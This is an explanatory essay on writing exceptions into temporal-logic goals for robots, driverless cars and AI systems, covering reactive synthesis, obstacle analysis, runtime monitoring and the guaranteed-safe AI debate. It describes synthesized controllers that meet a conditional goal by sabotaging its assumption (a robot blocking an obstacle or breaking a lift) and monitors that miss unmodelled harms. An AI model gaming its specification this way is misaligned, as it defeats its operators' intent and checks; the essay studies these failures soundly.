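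The robot could do its job by waiting for the obstacle to pass and then moving. Instead, the synthesis tool slugs produced a strategy in which the robot abandons its task and blocks the obstacle. If the obstacle moves to the upper row, the robot goes to the lower left cell and stays there forever. The obstacle needs that cell, so the assumption becomes false. If the obstacle doesn't move at first, the robot parks in the middle column and blocks it there.

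Majumdar and colleagues repeated this in larger mazes and compared the standard algorithm with their own. The table gives the number of states in each controller. For the last column, they let the obstacle move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, so that the robot could no longer make the assumption false.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Their algorithm | Standard algorithm, blocking impossible |
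|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 (blocks) | 46 | 35 |
| 3 × 10 | 34 (blocks) | 1,401 | 1,119 |
| 3 × 20 | 64 (blocks) | 5,799 | 3,926 |
| 25 × 2 | 94 (blocks) | 2,144 | 744 |
| 63 × 2 | 397 (blocks) | 14,259 | 4,938 |

The standard algorithm blocked the obstacle in every maze where this was possible. The blocking controllers were also far smaller, since parking in one cell takes less planning than visiting twenty cells in turn. The paper's own algorithm was slower, taking 201 seconds in the 3 × 20 maze, compared with 21 for the standard algorithm.

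That algorithm looks for *non-conflicting* controllers, which always leave the environment able to do what it is assumed to keep doing. Majumdar and colleagues prove that if the environment does so, the controller also meets its guarantee.

Adding a clause to the formula cannot replace this requirement. A trace records what the obstacle did, but not whether it could have done something else. If the obstacle never reaches its corner, the trace may look the same whether the robot blocked the way or the obstacle never headed there. Being non-conflicting is therefore a property of the whole controller, and the tool has to check it separately.

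The remedy has limits, some of which Majumdar and colleagues discuss. It assumes that the environment is as flexible as the model allows. If the obstacle had to recharge its battery in the lower left cell before going to the upper right, the "non-conflicting" robot might still block it. The remedy also protects only assumptions that something will keep happening, such as "the lift always comes back into service". Finally, it requires only that the environment *can* still succeed, so a hospital robot could make staff wait for the lift a hundred times as long as necessary, as long as it never blocked the lift permanently.

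A stricter policy is to allow only assumptions that the agent can't make false. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) includes this requirement in its definition of an environment assumption. Bloem and colleagues describe a test that swaps the roles and checks whether the environment can make the assumption true whatever the system does. They consider the condition rather strong. In the hospital it would exclude most assumptions about lifts, doors and corridors, because a robot can obstruct all of them.

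### Scoring the four cases

Bloem and colleagues attribute the problem to the truth values a conditional takes in its four possible cases. They compare the conditional with two alternatives, one for systems that should keep working when an assumption fails and one for systems that should cooperate with their environment.

| Assumption | Guarantee | Plain conditional | Keeps working | Cooperates |
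|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| false | true | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| true | false | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| false | false | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the hospital lift example, the assumption is that the lift works and the guarantee is that the medicine arrives. Under "keeps working", an honest attempt to deliver has an expected score of 0.90 × 2 = 1.8, while breaking the lift scores about 1.01. Under "cooperates", the scores are about 0.93 and 0.01. Both alternatives therefore remove the incentive to break the lift.

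But Bloem and colleagues mean the numbers only as an order of preference, which isn't enough for an agent that maximises an expected score. If the 2s under "keeps working" become 1.1, the order stays the same, but an honest attempt now scores 0.99 and breaking the lift scores almost exactly 1, so the robot would break the lift again. Whoever writes the goal therefore still has to choose numerical weights, which formulas were supposed to make unnecessary.

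The paper sets out four goals for a good controller. It should meet its guarantees when the assumptions are true, do as well as possible when they aren't, keep trying when success is possible but not certain, and help the environment fulfil the assumptions. None of the eleven approaches that Bloem and colleagues reviewed in 2014 met all four. They credited planning with Markov decision processes, the approach the hospital robot uses, with meeting only the third goal.

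One of the eleven approaches is to call a human operator when the controller can no longer guarantee success. The operator needs some warning, and the controller shouldn't call without good reason. This may be the most practical way to handle exceptions nobody foresaw, but it only works if an operator is available.

### Exceptions in traffic law

Traffic law shows how lists of exceptions grow. Legislators and courts have long been adding exceptions to it, and researchers have translated parts of it into temporal logic. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) translates rules for German motorways, drawing on statutes, an international convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. It uses a temporal logic whose operators can have time limits.

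Even their simplest rules have exceptions. A car must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but if another vehicle cuts in, the car has a few seconds to restore the distance. They set this to three seconds in their tests. A car must not stop on the motorway, unless it is in congestion or the vehicle directly ahead is standing still. We can write the second rule as

G(¬(congestion ∨ standing_vehicle_ahead) → ¬standstill)

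A car breaks this rule as written if it stops for a fallen tree or a person on the road, because neither is congestion or a vehicle.

The rule against driving faster than traffic in a lane to the left has three exceptions. A car may do so if traffic on the left is queuing or moving slowly and the car is only slightly faster, if a broad line separates the lanes, or if the car is on an access ramp. The ramp exception has its own exception, since it doesn't apply when traffic on the main carriageway is queuing or moving slowly.

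Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 37% of the vehicles obeyed every relevant rule, and only 63% kept a safe distance. Every vehicle obeyed the rule against stopping because none of them stopped, so the recordings contain no evidence about whether the exceptions to that rule are complete.

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff extended the work to junctions, which are harder, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022). They had to begin by listing what they left out, including pedestrians, cyclists, buses, congestion and signals from police officers. These omissions are reasonable for a research paper with limited space, but a car that followed the formulas on a real street would sometimes do the wrong thing.

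### "Unless otherwise directed"

In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) used several language models to translate 108 sections of Virginia's driving law into temporal logic. The sections average 273 words; 22.6% contain "unless" and 30.2% contain "except".

One section requires drivers to pull over for an emergency vehicle with its siren and lights on, and to stay there until it has passed, unless a police officer directs otherwise. The program's translation has this form:

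G((ambulance ∧ ¬officer) → F(pulled_over ∧ ((pulled_over U released) ∨ G pulled_over)))

Here *ambulance* stands for four propositions about an approaching emergency vehicle, *officer* means an officer is directing traffic, and *released* means the vehicle is no longer approaching or an officer has taken over.

Saha and colleagues present this formula as a success, and it does capture the structure of the section well. But a car can satisfy it without giving way to the ambulance. If the car drives on for an hour and then parks at the kerb, it has "eventually" pulled over, and *released* is already true because the ambulance has gone. The law requires drivers to pull over as quickly as conditions permit, which "eventually" doesn't express. A human driver would understand the formula's purpose, but an optimising agent might not pull over until the end of its trip.

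The exception also has a weakness, because it removes the duty to pull over when an officer is directing traffic but doesn't require the car to follow the officer's directions. The hospital's exception for emergencies likewise removes a rule without replacing it.

The evaluation wasn't designed to find such faults. For each formula, the researchers took one of the shortest traces that violated it and asked reviewers whether that trace broke the law. It did for 89 of 106 sections, or 84%. The researchers didn't check whether the formulas accept traces that break the law, and they acknowledge that checking one trace reveals little about the others.

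The main limitation they report is the program's vocabulary. One section defines aggressive driving through a series of specific offences, such as speeding and following too closely. The program had no propositions for these offences, so its translation is just G ¬aggressive_driving. Someone still has to decide which behaviour makes that proposition true, which is most of the difficulty.

### Driverless cars in a blackout

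Developers of driverless cars also have to write down or train in exceptions to ordinary driving rules, and companies and regulators have documented several cases in which this went wrong. These cases can't show that a temporal-logic formula failed, because the cars don't run on a single formula.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had foreseen that lights can fail, and its driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the blackout. But a car sometimes sends staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for a reply on streets that were already congested.

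Fortune (2025) reported that developers generally program such cars to stop in uncertain situations. That is a sensible default for one car, but it works badly when a whole fleet stops at once. Here the list included both the exception and the fallback to a human. It seems to have lacked a condition on the fallback itself, which works only if few cars need it at once. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that Waymo was updating its fleet to give the cars more context about region-wide power cuts, which adds another condition to the list.

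A known exception can also be hard to get right. Waymo issued a software recall in 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and in November 2026 the US road safety regulator began investigating whether the fix had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in the online registry The Machine Record. This suggests the fix may not have fully worked, though closer attention to the problem may also have produced more reports.

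Road closures have also caused repeated trouble. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a recall over cars that had driven past signs closing a ramp. On 30 November 2026, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. Maierhofer and colleagues left police signals, among other things, out of their rules for junctions, while the Virginia translation has a proposition for an officer directing traffic. Adding such a proposition is easier than getting the car to recognise the gesture and work out how long it applies.

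## Can the missing exceptions be found by analysis, or avoided by closing the environment?

The blackout in San Francisco exposed a gap in Waymo's rules while the cars were on the road. Engineers would rather find such gaps by analysis before deployment. If they can't, they can try to build agents that cope with gaps, or keep an agent to places where gaps are unlikely to matter.

### Working backwards from the negated goal

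Requirements engineers, who work out what a system should do before anyone builds it, call anything that can defeat a goal an *obstacle*. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), van Lamsweerde and Letier observe that first drafts of goals are usually too ideal. For example, the goal that an ambulance reaches every incident promptly will fail when the dispatcher picks a vehicle too far away or the caller gives a confused location.

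Their method needs a *domain theory*, Dom, which is a set of formulas about how the surroundings work. A formula O is an obstacle to a goal G if it meets two conditions:

- O and Dom together imply ¬G.
- O is consistent with Dom, so it could happen as far as anyone knows.

To find obstacles, the engineer negates the goal, looks in the domain theory for a rule whose conclusion matches part of the negation, and replaces that part with the rule's condition. The engineer repeats this on the result until the scenario is concrete enough to picture. For example, one goal is that people attend meetings they know about and can make. Its negation is that someone knows about a meeting and can make it but never attends. According to the domain theory, people attend only meetings that take place and are still convenient on the day, so one obstacle is a meeting that someone postpones forever and another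 is a last-minute impediment. People also attend only if they have the right date in mind, so a third obstacle is that someone doesn't have the right date in mind.

The clause G ¬restricted in the hospital robot's goal has the form "always q", for which van Lamsweerde and Letier have a ready-made pattern. If some condition p makes q false at the next step, then F p is an obstacle. Suppose the hospital's domain theory contains these rules:

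- G(pushed → X restricted): if somebody pushes the robot through the doorway of the isolation unit, it is in a restricted area at the next step.
- G(skid → X restricted): if the robot's wheels slip on the slope outside the unit, it rolls in.
- G(redrawn → X restricted): if the hospital redraws the unit's boundary around the robot, it is inside without having moved.

The obstacles are then F pushed, F skid and F redrawn. The first covers the porter from the evacuation example, and the third resembles the enlarged unit that took in the robot's dock. Van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest several responses to a known obstacle, such as preventing it, giving the job to someone else, weakening the goal, or limiting the damage afterwards. The hospital could put a non-slip surface on the slope and add a requirement that a robot inside the unit leave at once.

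### Complete relative to a theory

A set of obstacles O₁, …, Oₙ is *complete* if

{¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

The symbol ⊨ means "implies". In other words, if none of the obstacles ever happens, the domain theory guarantees the goal.

The hospital's three obstacles are not complete yet, because nothing in the theory excludes another way into the unit. They become complete if the robot starts outside and the author adds one more rule:

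G(¬restricted ∧ ¬pushed ∧ ¬skid ∧ ¬redrawn → X ¬restricted)

Under this rule, a robot outside the unit stays outside unless one of the three things happens. But the author wanted the analysis to find out whether there is a fourth way in. If a passing bed can catch the robot's frame and drag it into the unit, the rule is false, even though the proof of completeness is still valid.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier stress this dependence themselves, using an example based on a real aircraft incident. The software enables reverse thrust when the wheels are turning, on the assumption that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving on the runway. The known obstacles to that assumption are wheels that aren't out, wheels that are blocked, and aquaplaning, in which the plane slides on a film of water. This list is complete only if the theory contains a rule that the wheels turn in all other cases.

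An engineer can also complete any list of obstacles by adding one more, "the goal fails and none of the listed obstacles has occurred". The engineer then tries to break this obstacle down into specific causes. Until it is broken down, it is a catch-all like Thielscher's abnormality predicates.

The procedure is still useful, mainly because it produces specific questions for people who know the place. The domain theory can start small, and the engineer can ask nurses and porters how else the robot might end up in the unit. Later tools have automated much of the search, but the results are still complete only relative to the known properties of the domain. Van Lamsweerde and Letier tested the procedure on London's ambulance dispatching system, whose failures were already public. One obstacle they derived was that a dispatcher might reassign an ambulance before it had reached its first incident.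 That fault is realistic, but a trial on a system that has already failed can't measure how many unknown faults the method would catch in a new one.

### When a clause ought to fail

Obstacle analysis looks for events that would make the clause G ¬restricted false. It doesn't find the exception the hospital needed in the fire, which was a situation where the clause ought to be false. If the robot stays in the corridor and blocks the beds, the clause remains true, so there is no obstacle to report.

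To find that situation, the author needs a second goal. Van Lamsweerde and Letier treat conflicts between goals as a related but separate problem, in which the engineer looks for conditions that make several goals impossible to satisfy together. If the author adds the goal "if there is a fire, the beds get out", the engineer can derive that it conflicts with the ban when a fire breaks out while the robot is in the narrow corridor. Van Lamsweerde and Letier also recommend asking why each goal exists. The isolation unit's ban is presumably there to stop infections spreading, and an author who has written that down can better decide when to allow an exception. Somebody still has to think of moving the beds before the analysis can find this conflict.

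### Assumptions derived from defeats

Reactive synthesis offers a more automatic way to find missing conditions. If no controller can guarantee a formula, the synthesis tool can produce a *counter-strategy*, which is a way for the environment to make any controller violate the formula. In 2011, Wenchao Li, Lili Dworkin and Sanjit Seshia proposed using counter-strategies to find missing environment assumptions. The user writes templates for assumptions, and the program looks for an assumption that fits a template and rules out the counter-strategy.

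*Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) derives the templates from the counter-strategy itself. In one example, a lift serves three floors and may move up only when somebody has pressed a button. The designer adds a requirement that the lift visit every floor infinitely often. No controller can guarantee this, because the environment wins by never pressing a button.

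The program looks for formulas that are true of everything the environment might do under the counter-strategy, such as "from some point on, no button is ever pressed". It negates each of these to get a candidate assumption, then checks whether adding the candidate makes a controller possible. For the lift it found two that did:

- GF(b₁ ∨ b₂ ∨ b₃): somebody presses a button infinitely often.
- G(¬b₁ ∧ ¬b₂ ∧ ¬b₃ → X(b₁ ∨ b₂ ∨ b₃)): after any step without a button press, somebody presses one at the next step.

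Alur and colleagues consider the first more reasonable, and most people would agree. Under the second, passengers would press buttons at least every other step all night. Both make the formula achievable, so checking achievability doesn't show which is better.

In another trial, they took a working specification for a communication channel on a computer chip and deleted the assumption that the receiving devices are ready infinitely often. After analysing a single counter-strategy, the program proposed the deleted assumption along with alternatives, one of which would have stopped a component from ever requesting the channel after the first step. The search can also miss an assumption that would work. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019) refine this kind of search to find minimal sets of assumptions, so the user at least doesn't have to check superfluous ones.

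The program outputs a list of conditions that the controller needs its surroundings to meet, and the user has to check the building to see whether they hold. If people can stand in a doorway forever, the program may suggest assuming that the doorway is clear infinitely often. This is probably true of a ward entrance but false of a bricked-up door. The user also has to prevent the controller from breaking the new assumption itself, as the robot in the maze did.

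The method can also miss requirements that the author forgot. It starts only when a formula is impossible to guarantee, and leaving out a requirement makes a formula easier to guarantee. If the author forgets the fire door, there is no counter-strategy to learn from. The environment's moves are also limited to the formula's vocabulary, so a counter-strategy can't include a flooded corridor unless some proposition is about floods.

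### Doing as well as possible

A designer can accept that some conditions will be missing and build an agent that keeps trying when it can no longer guarantee success. *Best-effort synthesis*, which Benjamin Aminof, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Sasha Rubin introduced in 2021, looks for a strategy that no other strategy dominates. One strategy *dominates* another if it succeeds against every behaviour of the environment that the other succeeds against, and at least one more. At least one undominated strategy, called a best-effort strategy, always exists. If somebody might stand in the doorway forever, no strategy guarantees delivery. Driving to the doorway and going through when it is free still succeeds sometimes, whereas waiting on the dock never does. Driving therefore dominates waiting, so a best-effort robot leaves the dock.

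*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) defines three versions of a problem in which an agent has a list of weighted objectives that it can't guarantee all at once. In the paper's example, a robot has five equally valuable rooms to visit. One path certainly leads to Room 1. The other leads to a switch that the environment controls, after which the robot can visit either Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5.

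| Version | What the strategy maximises | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Max-guarantee | The value of the objectives it can promise in advance | Goes to Room 1 |
| Max-observation | The value it will have achieved by the end, in the worst case | Goes to the switch, for two rooms |
| Incremental max-observation | The same, recalculated after everything that happens | Goes to the switch, and changes course later if it can then be sure of a third room |

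For max-observation, the value of a strategy σ is

V(σ) = min over all environment behaviours of Σ V(φ), summed over the objectives φ that the run satisfies

In the worst case, the first two versions are no harder to compute than ordinary synthesis for this logic. Cao and colleagues tested all three versions on benchmark problems adapted from an annual synthesis competition, and solved a large fraction within the time limit with each.

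This would help the hospital robot after the porter has pushed it into the isolation unit, when every policy scored 0 under the original formula. Suppose the author instead lists three objectives: deliver; deliver and then dock; and deliver and then dock without ever entering a restricted area. After the push, the robot can no longer meet the third objective, but it can still meet the other two, so it has a reason to leave and deliver. The author can't list G ¬restricted on its own, because in this logic a run satisfies an objective as soon as one of its finite prefixes does. A robot that starts outside the unit would therefore satisfy the ban at step 0.

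The three objectives help, but only narrowly. They don't require the robot to leave the unit promptly, and they give a robot in the corridor no more reason than before to make way for the beds. The worst-case calculation can also be too pessimistic for a hospital. If people can block every doorway forever, every strategy, including staying on the dock, has a worst-case value of 0, so the max-observation robot has no reason to set off. Best-effort synthesis avoids this problem, but the robot still acts only to satisfy the formula. It would wedge the fire door open if that let it deliver in one more kind of situation.

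### Keeping the agent inside a domain

The designer can also leave the exceptions unlisted and keep the agent away from them. Developers of driverless cars define an *operational design domain*, the conditions under which a car is meant to drive itself, such as certain streets in certain weather. The hospital could restrict its robot to two floors and run it only when the corridors are dry and no alarm is sounding. Restrictions like these are meant to turn part of an open environment into a closed one.

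De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations*, show how such a restriction looks as a formula. They write Φ_d for the description of the domain and Φ_g₁, …, Φ_gₖ for the goals:

∀Φ_d → (∃Φ_g₁ ∧ … ∧ ∃Φ_gₖ)

Here ∀ means that every finite beginning of the run satisfies the description, and ∃ means that at least one does. The formula therefore requires every run that stays within the domain to eventually achieve each goal. Like the formula about the lift, it is a plain conditional, so an agent can also satisfy it by leaving the domain on purpose.

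The same paper has a version for goals that depend on a trigger, and notes that the agent may achieve the goal before or after the trigger occurs. Under this version, a delivery of medicine on Monday would count as the response to a request on Tuesday. Anyone who wants the medicine to arrive after the request has to specify that order in the formula.

A domain is useful only if the agent can tell when it has left it. *ModelPlex*, a method introduced by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer in 2014, checks this while the system is running. The designer first proves that a controller is safe in a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings. ModelPlex then uses the model to derive a condition that compares each set of sensor readings with the previous one and is true only if the model allows the change. When the condition is false, the system switches to a fallback.

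Suppose we model the hospital robot as always able to slow down by at least 2 metres per second squared. If it is moving at 1 metre per second and brakes for a tenth of a second, its speed should then be no more than 0.8 metres per second. On a wet floor, its measured speed might be 0.95. The check on its speed would fail, even though water isn't in the model or the formula. It would fail in the same way for spilled gel or a worn tyre.

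Of the methods here, this one best answers the qualification problem, because it detects causes that nobody listed. But it detects them through quantities in the model, such as speed, so it protects only what the proof covers. When the robot wedges the fire door open, its speed and position change as the model predicts, and the check passes at every step.

### What to do when the check fails

The simplest fallback, stopping when unsure, has qualifications of its own, as the blocked beds and the San Francisco blackout show. The goal's author therefore faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

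Another fallback is to hand control to a person. In *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, Li, Sadigh and colleagues study controllers that share control with a human operator, such as autopilots and driver-assistance systems. Assumptions derived from counter-strategies identify what the controller should monitor. If a controller can guarantee safe driving only while the car ahead keeps moving, it should alert the driver as soon as that assumption looks doubtful. As in the blackout, this fallback requires someone who is free to respond.

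In 2018, Nathan Fulton and Platzer described a method that restricts a reinforcement learner to actions proven safe, as long as its observations fit the model. When the observations stop fitting, the learner may try other actions, and it can be rewarded for returning to conditions that the model covers. This is sensible, because the proof no longer supports the permitted actions either, but the learner has no safety guarantee until it returns to those conditions.

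A 2019 follow-up gives the learner several candidate models. The learner discards any model that its observations contradict, and takes only actions that are safe in all the remaining ones. For the hospital robot, one model could have a dry floor and another a wet floor. The robot would drive slowly enough to be safe in both until it had ruled one out. This restores the guarantee if one of the candidates is accurate, so the designer still has to write a list, but of models instead of exceptions. That list is probably easier to write, since a single model with weak brakes covers water, gel and worn tyres.

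None of these fallbacks is best everywhere, so a reasonable design would choose among them according to where the robot is. For instance, the robot could pull in at the nearest wide part of the corridor and call for help. A fallback like this is much easier to analyse than the whole task, because it involves fewer actions and doesn't have to be efficient.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

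*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending this approach to powerful AI systems in general. Seshia, who worked on deriving assumptions, is a coauthor. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The proof may be about probabilities, for example that the chance of a violation is below some limit.

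Critics reply that the first two components, the world model and the specification, can't be completed for an open environment. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof about symbols applies to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. Nobody has models of biology or human society that are nearly detailed enough, and nobody could measure the present state of the world well enough to use them. This is the qualification problem applied to the world model. The specification has the ramification problem, because its author has to decide in advance which of countless indirect effects are unacceptable.

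Suppose a proof limits the chance of a violation to one in a million runs when the model is accurate, and the model is inaccurate in one run in a thousand. The chance of a violation could then be as high as about one in a thousand, almost all of it due to the model's inaccuracy. A stronger proof would barely lower that chance, and in an open environment we can only guess how often the model is inaccurate.

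The proponents explicitly offer a guarantee relative to the model, so they don't claim certainty about the world. They also have a good answer to the demand for detail, because a model can allow more than really happens. If the model lets a door close at any moment for any reason, the designer doesn't have to list the reasons, and a proof that covers all the model's possibilities also covers the real ones. But a very permissive model may leave no useful guarantee to prove. If doors may stay closed forever, no robot can guarantee a delivery, so the designer has to add an assumption again.

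Another reply is to narrow the task. A system that controls a power grid or a hospital robot needs a model of only that setting, and a specification that rules out particular disasters is shorter than a complete account of human values. The system can also monitor its model as it runs and fall back when the model fails. These replies seem strong for engineered settings but are weaker for a general assistant that can send email, write software and hire people, because its actions can have effects in almost any domain.

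A permissive model also helps only with facts it represents. It can let the fire door close for any reason, but making it more permissive will not add a missing variable for smoke on the ward. So I expect the programme to do better with the qualification problem than with the ramification problem.

In 2026, De Giacomo and colleagues published a method that makes the guarantees easier to compute. It handles formulas that combine "always" and "eventually" requirements, which include the hospital robot's goal. They report that synthesis for these formulas is now practically as efficient as for the simpler logic of finite runs. Like every other method here, theirs takes the description of the domain as an input. The dispute therefore now depends mostly on how many useful tasks have a domain that somebody can describe well enough, and much less on whether a program can find the proof. Neither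 side has measured how many such tasks there are.

### Judgment where the rules run out

People handle most exceptions without a list of them. A porter who knows why the isolation unit is off limits will push a bed through it to escape a fire. Developers of language models increasingly want their systems to handle exceptions this way.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment for situations "their instructions don't explicitly address", while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The spec now groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to what people intend, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, supporting people's own agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around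 Five Core Values* (2026), the revision also drops much of the detailed style guidance and adds a section on using context to work out what people want.

A model that reliably behaved this way would solve the sixth situation in which people write incomplete goals, where a nurse expects the robot to be quiet without having asked. It would also have a reason to move out of the way of the beds. But nobody can compute a satisfaction probability for "care", so the designer gives up the independent check that made formulas attractive. OpenAI also acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new document, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on Reuters.

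It isn't clear how well models can learn judgment in hard cases from written principles. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations support, so a model can't learn from them what to do when considerations conflict. The evacuation is such a conflict, between infection control and getting patients out. The Spec also keeps some firm safety boundaries that users and developers can't override. Whoever writes those boundaries has to get the exceptions right in advance, as does anyone who writes G ¬restricted.
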